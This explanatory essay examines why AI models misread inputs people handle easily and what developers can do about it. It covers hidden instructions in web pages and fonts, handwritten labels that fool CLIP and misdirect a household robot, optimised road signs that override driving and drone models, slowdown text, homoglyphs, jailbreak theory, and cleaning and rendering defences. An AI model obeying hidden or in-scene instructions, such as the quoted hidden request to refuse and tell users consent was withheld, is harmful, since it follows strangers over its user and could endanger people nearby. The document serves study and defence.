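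Sans AI's web version contains a milder example. Alongside the disguised text is a hidden request for AI systems not to read or reproduce the page, and to tell their users that the author has withheld consent. Many people would sympathise with the author's wish to refuse permission. But a model that obeyed the request would be following a stranger's instruction that its user couldn't see, which is also how a harmful prompt injection works.

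### A written label beside an object

Hidden text and special fonts work because a person sees something different from what the model receives. In a typographic attack, the person and the model can both read the words but give those words different roles.

The classic example comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021), which studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with descriptions. According to *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026), sticking a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP identify the object as whatever was written on it.

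CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text. It turns a picture into one vector and a description into another, and training moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, software compares its vector u with the vector v of each possible description, using the cosine similarity

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The model chooses the description whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Suppose somebody photographs a clock next to a note that reads "taxi". The clock moves the picture's vector towards the description "clock", and the written word moves it towards "taxi". The comparison uses only this one vector for the picture, so it has no separate step for checking whether the word names the object or is merely next to it.

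In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note. Nine people took the photographs with their own phones. For comparison, the researchers covered the writing in a second copy of each picture. The model then had to choose between the object and the word on the note.

The notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models that match pictures with text. Words added by computer lowered it by an average of 36 points. The researchers also tested larger models that answer in words. The table shows some of the results, with one of OpenAI's CLIP models in the first row.

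| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

Guessing would give the right answer half the time. The CLIP model in the first row did worse, choosing the written word in about two thirds of the pictures, while GPT-4o almost always chose the object. Models with a larger language component were usually misled less often by the notes, although the 90-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the much smaller Gemma 3 27B. Among the 99 matching models, performance depended heavily on the training data but not clearly on size.

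Models that cut pictures into smaller patches were generally more easily misled, and larger notes had a stronger effect. Both findings make sense if a model has to be able to read a handwritten word before the word can mislead it.

The test is somewhat artificial. The two-way choice excludes the natural answer, "a clock with a note that says taxi", and the main results include no score for people, though probably few people would call the clock a taxi. The newest model in the table dates from 2025, and current ones may do better still.

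### From a wrong label to a wrong object

A robot that misidentifies an object may then pick it up. Iranmanesh and Liu studied this in a simulated home, where a robot had to find a named object, grasp it and carry it to a given place. They put stickers with the object's name elsewhere in the rooms. If the robot's camera captured a sticker and another object together, CLIP could label that object with the name on the sticker.

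The robot stored the label in a three-dimensional map of the home and used the map to plan its next steps. It therefore kept the wrong label after the sticker had gone out of view. In some runs, it drove to the wrong object, picked it up and delivered it. A person looking for a cup who found a sticker that said "cup" would keep looking.

The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 runs (67.8%). The researchers chose these 59 from a set of 1,199 because the robot failed most of its tasks even without stickers, and they wanted only cases where any failure could clearly be blamed on the stickers.

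The robot's original software would not have made this mistake, as Iranmanesh and Liu acknowledge, because it recognised objects with a different program that written words don't mislead. They added CLIP because several other robot designs rely on it. The study is good evidence of how a wrong label can spread through a robot's later decisions, but the 67.8% figure can't be used to estimate how many household robots have the weakness.

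### A sign that works as an order

Some newer robots and experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. Words in the scene can then influence a decision directly, without first changing what the model takes an object to be. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with readable signs and four systems. They describe such a model with the formula

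y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)).

In the formula, I is the camera image and p is the developer's written prompt. The functions f_v and f_t turn them into vectors, and the language model f_l uses both sets of vectors to produce its decision y. The same language model interprets the developer's instructions in p and a stranger's sign in I. The formula does not mark words from p as orders and words from I as only part of the view, so the model has to learn this distinction.

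In one scene, pedestrians were crossing in front of a car controlled by DriveLM, a research driving system that here used GPT-4o. Someone held up a sign that said "Proceed", and the system correctly decided to stop. It also ignored a sign that said "Go Onward". When the researchers changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign but kept the word, the system decided to drive on.

The researchers then used software to search for wording and appearance that would work across many images of a scene. The most successful signs changed the decision in 95.5% of attempts on a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% on DriveLM and 72.8% on simulated drone landings. The best result on a real robotic vehicle was at least 87%. These are the highest rates from a deliberate search by attackers who could query the target model and knew its general instructions. An ordinary sign that happens to be in the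 wrong place would presumably change decisions much less often.

A human driver would have other reasons to discount the "Proceed" sign. The driver knows that traffic lights and police officers can direct traffic and that a stranger with a placard normally can't. The pedestrians also matter more than the sign, whoever holds it. Many people would still obey a convincing fake "road closed" sign. A model can't solve the problem by ignoring all writing, because stop signs are writing too, and it must obey them.

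A sign can cause trouble by delaying a model's decision, even if the decision stays the same. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, searched for readable text that makes a model reason at great length before it answers. The time a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text it generates. The strongest example made one of three models take 6.96 times as long as usual, and a printed version still made responses take up to 4.74 times as long. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during a one-second decision, but about 66 metres if that decision takes 4.74 seconds. This assumes the car waits for the model before responding, and a sensible design would have a faster system for emergencies.

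### What each added kind of input changes

A product that works only from a page's code can miss a message that a font reveals. If it also takes a screenshot, it receives that message, along with every word in the page's pictures and advertisements. It can then be misled by lettering such as Decoy Font's, which makes no difference to a model that receives only typed characters.

Putting a harmful request in an image doesn't always make a model more likely to comply. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models harmful requests both as typed text and as images of text. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied much less often when the request was in an image. The format made almost no difference for a Qwen model and only a modest difference for a Mistral model. The researchers had switched off the providers' additional safeguards and told the models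 to follow the instructions in the image, so the results show whether a model refuses a harmful request, but not how often it would mistake writing in the background for an instruction.

The same study found that very small or heavily blurred text had much less effect. Tilting the text roughly halved compliance in three of the models but made little difference to GPT-4o. A camera on a moving vehicle captures a street sign from several distances and angles, and rarely gets a sharp, straight view, so text that works in a prepared image may not work on the road.

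A camera also changes who can reach the model. Someone usually chooses which file to upload or which page to open, but a robot's camera takes in whatever is in front of it. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who never touches the robot or its software. The attacker still has to put a sign where the robot will pass, and people nearby may notice it. The senders of the phishing emails did not have to be near their targets, and they could reach more than a million recipients in a day.

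Memory makes an error last longer, as it did when the robot kept a sticker's word in its map. When a system can also act, a person can lose the last chance to notice the error. The visitor to LayerX's page still had to run the command, and several vendors relied on that when they closed the case. An agent that ran commands for its user might not give the user that chance. None of the studies discussed here tested speech or other sounds, so we can't judge from them what a microphone would add.

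## Why do people and models fail on different inputs?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models can fail on inputs that people find easy. The model may rely on cues too faint for people to see, or on shortcuts that people don't use. It may receive the input in a form that leaves out information that people use. Or it may interpret the input correctly but fail to apply the caution it learned in safety training. The failures differ so much that more than one of these explanations is probably right.

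### Cues that are real but fragile

Developers usually train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, only to give correct labels, so the training doesn't favour cues that people would recognise. If a faint pattern of pixels is slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, the classifier can use it just as it uses ears and tails. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier by altering such patterns so that they indicate the wrong category.

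They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. Let the label y be +1 for one category and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if, on average, it points towards the correct label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0.

E stands for the average over all inputs. The feature is also robust if it still points the right way after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

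E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A feature that passes only the first test is a real cue, but an attacker can turn it against the classifier.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use an artificial case to show how such cues add up. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers, and each number is 0.03 · y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single number has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. Averaging all 10,000 divides the noise by √10,000 = 100, so the average has a mean of 0.03 · y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. It has the correct sign with probability

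Φ(0.03 / 0.01) = Φ(3) = 99.87%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than z standard deviations above its mean.

Now suppose an attacker shifts every number by 0.06 against the label. The mean in the direction of the label falls from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(−3) = 0.13%. No single number looks suspicious, because 0.06 is small compared with the noise. The attack works because averaging cancels most of the random noise but not 10,000 small shifts in the same direction.

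The full version of the example adds one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and that small shifts can't reverse. A classifier that used only this feature would be 95% accurate with or without an attack. A classifier has to use the weak features too to reach 99% on ordinary inputs, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that an attacker can then lower its accuracy to 19% or less.

Critics doubt that real images force the same choice between accuracy and robustness. After the shift, the 10,000 numbers look exactly like those of the other category, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the shifted inputs don't meet its definition of adversarial examples. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification, partly because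 images of different categories are well separated in standard collections. But classifiers might still rely on fragile cues even if a better training method could avoid them.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether classifiers can learn useful patterns that people don't notice. They altered a picture of a dog, for instance, just enough for an ordinary classifier to label it a cat, and then changed its label to "cat". They did this to a whole training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on normal ones from ten categories. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

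In a stricter version, every picture of a given category received the same wrong label, so the visible ears and tails consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7% of ordinary pictures right. It must have learned from the tiny changes, so they contained information that also helps classify ordinary pictures.

This would explain why changes designed for one model often fool another, since models trained on similar pictures are likely to learn similar cues. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that these cues can't just be accidents of one training set. But the cues may not be the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that another researcher built without using such cues, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names a different cause in its title. Superposition means a network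 stores more features than it has separate dimensions for, so the features overlap.

Fragile cues explain errors caused by tiny pixel changes better than errors caused by readable symbols. The toy attack needs thousands of small, coordinated shifts, which an attacker usually finds with a computer. A # inside a word or a `~` after a request is a single obvious change, and the person who types it may not be trying to fool the model. People can see the symbol and ignore it, but they may not see the pixel changes.

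The definition can cover some changes that people can see, because it doesn't specify which changes an attacker may make. Pictures that contain the word "taxi" presumably often show taxis, so the word is a useful cue for a model such as CLIP. It is also a fragile cue if an attacker may stick a note that says "taxi" beside a clock.

### Shortcuts that usually work

A model can also rely too heavily on cues that people see but give less weight. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and image classifiers on pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects. One picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People go by the shape, but ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Its next choices were a lemur and a black swan, and all other labels, including cats, shared the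 remaining 0.1% or so.

The network's reliance on texture came from its training data. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on copies of the photographs repainted in different styles, so that texture no longer indicated the category, it learned to use shape instead.

Later designs seem to rely on shape a little more. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a picture, with a newer model based on attention. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but on a measure of reliance on shape, the convolutional network scored 41.7% and the attention model 46.9%. Both models only classified images, so these figures don't show how much today's vision-language models rely on shape compared with texture.

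If models fail because they rely on shortcuts, they should fail when their usual cue points to the wrong answer, and different training should help. Results on writing hidden in photographs fit both predictions for some models. Qwen3.5-9B did better when the researchers shrank the picture to remove fine detail, and much better after training on suitable examples. Gemini's answer to the altered jug puzzle also looks like a shortcut, because puzzles that resemble the familiar one usually have the same solution. Reading the friendly `~` as a folder may be another, since `~` in a command normally does refer to one.

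But almost any error can look like a shortcut in hindsight. The explanation is more convincing when researchers change the suspected cue and measure the effect, as Geirhos and Michaelis did, but nobody has done this for the `~`.

### What the input leaves out

Some models fail because they don't receive the information that people use. Typed text doesn't include the shapes of letters, and the code of a web page may not include the words that its font displays. If that is the only problem, a model should do better when it receives a picture of what the person sees. The best models should then have no trouble with a Cyrillic а that looks like a Latin a, because they read ordinary print in pictures almost as well as typed text.

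A poor input format often makes a task harder but not impossible. For instance, language models could recover many words from their individual letters. The format also can't fully explain why some models handled the same invisible characters far better than others, though the models may have split the characters into different tokens.

People lose information too. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that human vision is sharp only near the centre and is blurry and nearly colour-blind towards the edges. A model can process fine detail across the whole image file. Some adversarial changes are too small to alter any pixel on an ordinary display, so a person may resist the attack only because the change never reached their eyes.

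### Abilities that reach further than safety training

Developers train a chat model on a very wide range of text and then use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model's general abilities therefore extend to more kinds of input than its refusals do. The paper calls this mismatched generalisation. The model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form but fail to refuse it. The paper also describes a separate problem, in which the model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe.

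In this explanation, unlike the others, the model reads the input correctly. If it is right, a weaker model may look safer only because it can't understand the unusual request. The emoji results fit this prediction, but they cover only four models.

Putting a harmful request in an unusual form doesn't always make a model more likely to comply. In one study, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied much less often with harmful requests in images than with typed ones. Their developers may have trained them specifically on such images, but the study can't show whether they did.

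*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested inputs designed to fall further outside safety training than attacks that models already resist, and reports that the results support the hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hypothesis prominent but describes the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood". The hypothesis is hard to test from outside the company that trained the model, because researchers who don't know what the safety training covered may have to guess from the failures, and then they can't use the same failures to confirm the guess.

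### Is the difference as deep as it looks?

People and models can behave very differently without having very different abilities. Firestone separates competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one that rests on a surface. They know something about gravity but lack the motor control to act on it.

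A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence of a difference in competence than a failure to speak.

Firestone suggests that researchers give machines human limitations, give people machine limitations, or adapt the task to each. In one study, people's ability to recognise an object in a cropped picture dropped suddenly once the crop became too small, while a network's ability declined gradually. This apparently fundamental difference depended on the researchers' choice of crops, which suited people. When another team chose crops that suited the network, the network's performance dropped suddenly too.

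Firestone's best candidate for a deep difference between people and networks is a test of whether two shapes are the same. The task is trivial for people, but nine networks did little or no better than chance, and none of his suggested adjustments seemed likely to help. Some researchers took such results to mean that a network needs feedback connections, which carry information from later stages back to earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined visual reasoning tasks in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* and concluded that feedback might not be necessary.

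The same caution applies to language models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends Firestone's distinction to them, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work in which extra test demands hid what a model could do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine machines' results sceptically but compare them with an inflated idea of what humans can do. People's abilities therefore need checking too. For example, two human readers tested by another team recovered only about a third of the hidden text in the *SemVink* images.

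Models that couldn't read shaded letters in a large picture read them almost perfectly in a small one, so they had the ability to read them. But no frame rate helped any model read the words made of moving dots, so those models may have lacked the ability to use motion.

Performance is what counts for someone who relies on an AI assistant, because an assistant that misses a warning does the same harm whether or not it could have read the warning under better conditions. But the distinction between performance and ability helps to explain the failure and suggests whether changing the conditions might be enough to prevent it.

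### Can people be fooled by the same images?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, combined two of the adjustments that Firestone later recommended. They put a layer that imitates the eye's uneven sharpness in front of ten image classifiers and searched for image changes that fooled all ten together. They showed the altered pictures to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds each. The changes were large enough to see, but people with unlimited time generally still recognised the object.

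Participants had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. Of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 29 made more mistakes on altered pictures than on clean ones. Any visible disturbance might cause mistakes, so the researchers also tested pictures with the same changes added upside down. Twenty-two of the 35 did worse when the changes were the right way up.

In another condition, people had to label a picture as a cat or a dog when it showed neither. For instance, the researchers altered a picture of an aeroplane so that classifiers would label it a dog. People chose the targeted category more often than chance would predict. This is better evidence that people and classifiers share an error, because a disturbance that only hid details would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

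Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict a classifier's mistakes when they had time to look. In eight online experiments with 1,800 people in total, most participants guessed which label a machine had given to a strange picture, such as an orange-yellow blob that it had called a bagel. In one experiment, participants instead chose the label they thought fit best. Most people matched the machine more often than chance, and the researchers concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to such errors.

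Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement between people and machines. Participants chose from 48 labels, and the original measure counted them as agreeing with the machine above chance even if they matched it on only two of 48 pictures. By that measure, 45% of participants who couldn't see the pictures would also have counted as agreeing. The table compares the original measure with the average share of pictures on which people and machines agreed.

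| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange pattern, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Strange pattern, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Strange pattern, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Strange pattern, choose the best of 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Pattern like television static, match one of 8 to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
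| Altered digit, choose among 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with an altered corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D object, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 people agreed with the machine on even half of the pictures. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were guessing from simple features such as colour. To test this, they offered four labels for each of ten pictures, all sharing an obvious feature with the picture. A glowing orange curve, for example, could be a volcano, a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. People agreed with the machine 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. When the alternatives were chosen at random, agreement was 49.8%. The machine had chosen its label from a thousand options with over 99% confidence.

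So people can predict some of these errors, but often only when the other answer choices are poor. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could predict the errors caused by the faint changes that started this research, such as those that make a classifier call a panda a gibbon.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much fainter changes and let people take as long as they liked to answer. In one experiment, 389 people compared two versions of the same picture, each altered towards a different wrong category. For example, they might have to say which of two nearly identical pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the version altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time. A classifier that the researchers hadn't used to make the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time.

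Chance is 50%, so the changes moved people by 2 points and the classifier by 35. The effect on people was statistically reliable, but it is a very slight bias that appears only when they can't answer from the main content of the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues also report an experiment with briefly shown pictures, but its participant numbers match those of Elsayed and colleagues exactly, so it is probably the same data and not an independent confirmation. They add that some of the effect in that experiment may come from changes that covered important details, since a version without a time limit also produced slightly more errors than its control.

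These studies suggest that people and image classifiers respond to some of the same things, but they confirm that classifiers are far easier to mislead. None of the studies tested language models or used altered text, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a `~` or an invisible character.

### Bringing machine perception closer to ours

If models misread inputs because they learned different cues than people did, changing what they learn should help. Tsipras and colleagues found that classifiers trained on images altered to fool them used features that made more sense to people, though this training made them less accurate on ordinary pictures when training data was plentiful. Firestone cites networks that became more resistant to distortions when researchers gave them a humanlike area of sharp central vision or imitated an early stage of the brain's visual system.

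Veerabadran and colleagues found that changes designed to fool the attention model swayed people more than changes designed to fool the convolutional model. The attention model's changes tended to follow edges in the picture, and how strongly they did so was weakly related to people's choices. Relying on shape may therefore bring a model closer to human vision. The team suggests that richer training data, training on several tasks, and explicitly representing depth and separate objects could also narrow the gap.

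Peng and colleagues' training experiment is more direct evidence that a model can learn to use the information people use. But their model learned only one kind of reading, so we can't infer that it now sees more like a person in general.

Human perception isn't always the right standard for a model. Ilyas and colleagues note that a fragile cue can predict labels as well as any other, and that relying on it looks like a mistake only when judged by a human idea of similarity. A model that detected a disease from a pattern no doctor could see might be valuable. For text that people can read, though, the correct reading is still what the writer meant.

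### Which explanation fits which failure?

No experiment has tested all four explanations against each other, so the ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Failure | Fragile cues | Shortcuts | Missing or distorted input | Narrow safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes to many pixels | Good | Partial | Partial: the eye may miss the change | Poor |
| Lookalike or invisible characters in words | Poor | Poor | Good, but models differ widely | Poor |
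| Web page with a special font | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Familiar puzzle with a changed number | Poor | Good | Partial: the digit may be a lookalike | Poor |
| Friendly `~` taken for code | Poor | Partial: nobody has tested the cue | Poor | Poor |
| Written label beside an object | Partial: only if a note counts as a permitted change | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Writing hidden in a photograph | Partial | Good for some models | Partial | Poor |
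| Words that only motion reveals | Poor | Untested | Partial: models may combine frames too late | Poor |
| Harmful request with emojis, understood but not refused | Poor | Poor | Partial for weaker models | Good, but from few models |

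## What can developers do about it, and what does each remedy leave open?

These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. Software can remove invisible characters from a word before a model receives it, but it can't delete every `~`, because many genuine commands need one. Developers can clean the text, compare it with what the user sees, build or train the model differently, change its instructions, or limit the harm an agent can do when it misreads something.

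### Cleaning the text

Normalisation replaces variant characters with one standard form. *Data interference* (2025) describes the two kinds of equivalence on which Unicode bases its four such forms. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as the single character Å and an A followed by a separate ring, should always look and behave the same. Compatibility-equivalent characters, such as an ordinary A and the wider A in some East Asian text, share a meaning but may look different. The NFKC form merges both kinds.

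| Stored text | After NFKC | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A followed by a separate ring | Å as one character | The same letter, now stored in one way |
| Ａ, a full-width letter (code point 65,313) | A (code point 65) | An ordinary letter |
| ① | 1 | An ordinary digit without its circle |
| x² | x2 | A different meaning |
| cаt with a Cyrillic а | cаt with a Cyrillic а | No change |

The x² example, from UnicodeFYI's *NFKC (Compatibility Composition)*, matters for any system that receives maths problems. NFKC doesn't change the Cyrillic а because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin a. *Stringalign* (2026) points out that normalisation can't give such lookalikes the same code point.

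To deal with homoglyphs, developers need a table that matches each lookalike to the letter it imitates. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested NFKC and a lookalike table on a detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Homoglyphs fooled the detector 41% of the time both before and after NFKC, and 2% of the time after the lookalike table.

A longer table of lookalikes can remove more substituted characters but also change more text that nobody had altered. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors with a table of 47 lookalikes, most of them Cyrillic or Greek, and with the Unicode Consortium's full list, which has 1,861 entries that lead to basic Latin characters. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short table. But it also rewrote 15% of the unaltered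 documents, compared with 3%, partly because it maps many different characters to the same letter. For example, it turns a lookalike of capital I into a small l. Four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more human writing than before with the full list, while none did with the short table.

Replacing lookalike letters with a table also requires knowing the language of the text. The Russian word сор, which means "litter", consists entirely of letters with Latin lookalikes, so a simple table would turn it into the English word "cop". Software could replace letters only in words that mix alphabets, such as "cаt" with a Cyrillic "а", but it would then miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes.

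Invisible characters are easier to remove. When Shill and Nandi deleted the ones they had inserted, all nine detectors performed as they had on clean text, and 97% of the documents matched the originals exactly. The other 3% differed only because NFKC normalization had changed characters that were in the originals.

Software that deletes every invisible character damages ordinary text. The emoji for a woman astronaut consists of a woman, an invisible joining character and a rocket, so deleting the joiner leaves a woman next to a rocket. The Scottish flag would become a plain black flag, and some Persian words would change meaning. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) therefore recommends that filters target the specific patterns people use to hide text, rather than whole categories of characters. It suggests putting the filter in the tokeniser, so the model never receives the hidden text.

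*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a more aggressive cleaning program, used in detecting AI-written text. It replaces lookalike characters, removes accents and deletes every character in Unicode's "format" category, which includes the joiner in the astronaut emoji. This may be acceptable for English, but in Vietnamese, where accents mark tone, it would make the words for "ghost" (ma) and "but" (mà) identical. The paper also reports that cleaning worked when the detector was in use but did harm during training, because it removed the altered examples the detector could have learned from.

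Cleaning takes very little computing time, but it can't undo misspellings or synonym swaps, because they contain only ordinary letters. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the share of machine-written texts that one detector caught fell from 74% to 30%.

A language model could rewrite the whole input in its own words. This would remove most oddities of spelling but might remove information the system needs. Shill and Nandi tried this on 200 documents. A detector gave a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one 95% of the time before rewriting and 81% of the time after. The rate fell because the new wording reflected the rewriting model more than the original author.

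### Reading what the user sees

Cleaning the text can't help with a page like LayerX's, where a font displayed meaningless characters as readable English. The software has to render the page, read the resulting picture and compare it with the stored text.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool of this kind for PDF files and web pages. The tool first searches the stored text for passages that resemble any of ten phrases common in hidden instructions. When it finds one, it renders the smallest part of the page that should contain the passage, runs character recognition on the picture, and lists the words that are in the file but not in the picture. If those words overlap with the suspicious passage, the tool reports it. The method doesn't depend on how someone hid the text, and in made-up test documents it worked for white text, tiny text, text outside the page and a font that drew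 every letter as a blank.

Murray also collected 119 real documents, including CVs and research papers, that contained instructions to AI systems. The tool detected hidden text in all 113 documents where the instructions were hidden and flagged none of the 6 where they were visible. This result probably overstates the tool's accuracy, because Murray found many of the documents by searching for phrases that were also on the tool's list. Both the search and the tool might miss instructions in unusual wording.

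The tool checked 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and raised three alarms, all false. Its character recognition had misread unfamiliar letters in two of the papers and very small print in the third. The conference's organisers had reported hidden instructions in some accepted papers, but the tool found none. The authors may have removed them before Murray downloaded the files, or the tool may have missed them. Checking each paper took about 68 seconds on a laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set.

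The tool would probably have missed the message on LayerX's page, because the stored text contained no suspicious phrases. To catch it, the tool would have to look for dangerous instructions in the picture and then check whether they also appear in the file. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes more generally that checking only the stored text or only the picture can miss content that appears only in the other.

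### Ten bad pages in a million

Comparing all the stored text on every page with the picture of that page would produce many false alarms, because the two often differ for innocent reasons. The text may be inside a closed menu, it may describe an image only for blind users, or the character recognition may make a mistake.

Suppose a company checks a million pages, of which ten have been tampered with. Suppose also that the comparison detects all ten, and that it finds a disagreement on 1% of the honest pages. The number of false alarms is

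0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000,

so the share of alarms that are real is

10 / (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%.

Someone who spent two minutes on each alarm would need more than 330 hours to find the ten bad pages, and would probably stop paying attention long before the end. At the 0.092% false-alarm rate that Murray measured on the conference papers, there would be about 920 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 93 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, no more than about one honest page in 100,000 could cause one. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how many web pages are set up to mislead AI models.

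A product could give the model the words from the picture whenever the two versions disagree, instead of raising an alarm every time. The model and the user would then at least start from the same text, and a harmless disagreement would take some computing time rather than a person's attention. But the model would lose the descriptions written for blind users, and it would get the wrong words whenever the image reader misread the lettering.

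### When two readers share a weakness

Comparing the answers of two readers is most useful when they make different mistakes. The chance that both miss a problem is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first has missed).

If two readers each miss 10% of the problems and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of the problems get past both. If they always miss the same ones, the second reader catches nothing the first missed, and 10% still get through.

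Models built in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes. All six models that İncidelen and colleagues tested almost always missed the soft shading in full-size images, so a developer who compared two of them would usually have found that they agreed. All eleven assistants failed on LayerX's page, and another assistant that worked from the page's code would probably have failed too.

A program that reads text differently from the model makes a better check, even if it is less capable overall. The older character-recognition programs that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested on Greek and Arabic were much less likely than vision-language models to make mistakes when the letters were scrambled. A disagreement between such a program and the model could reveal that the model had corrected the text instead of copying it. But the older programs also make mistakes, which would add false alarms.

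### Changing how a model learns to read text

Eger and colleagues, who showed how badly the language software of 2019 handled lookalike characters, also tried three defences. They trained the software on text in which they had replaced 20% of the characters. They represented each character with a vector made from its picture, so that letters of similar shape had similar vectors. And they used a rule to replace each unusual character with the ordinary one that looked most like it.

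| Defence | Where it helped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Training on altered text | Labelling phrases: 17 points better with half the characters replaced | No help for pronunciation when the replacements were new |
| Vectors from pictures | Large gains for pronunciation | Slightly worse at labelling words and phrases |
| Both together | Labelling nouns, verbs and so on: about 20 points better, against 12 for training alone | Labelling phrases stayed below 60% of its normal score with 90% of characters replaced |
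| Replacing unusual characters by rule | Nearly normal scores on accented letters | Usually weaker than the combination on harder replacements, and it damaged some foreign words |

The points are percentages of the software's score on clean text. The picture vectors hurt performance on two of the tasks when used alone, but improved it on one of them when combined with training on altered text. Apparently the software has to be trained on altered text before it learns to use information about shape. Training with random replacements also helped, though less than with lookalikes.

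A more radical option is to drop the tokeniser. A byte-level model processes the individual bytes that a computer uses to store text. A `#` in the middle of "read" can't stop the model from joining "re" and "ad", because it never joins them. But the model still receives different numbers for lookalike letters. In the usual encoding, the Latin a is one byte, 97, and the Cyrillic а is two, 208 and 176. Invisible characters add bytes too. Eger and colleagues' main model built each word from its characters, with no fixed list of word pieces, and still failed on lookalikes, so removing the tokeniser is probably not enough by itself. Removing it also makes English input several times longer, so the model is slower and more expensive to run.

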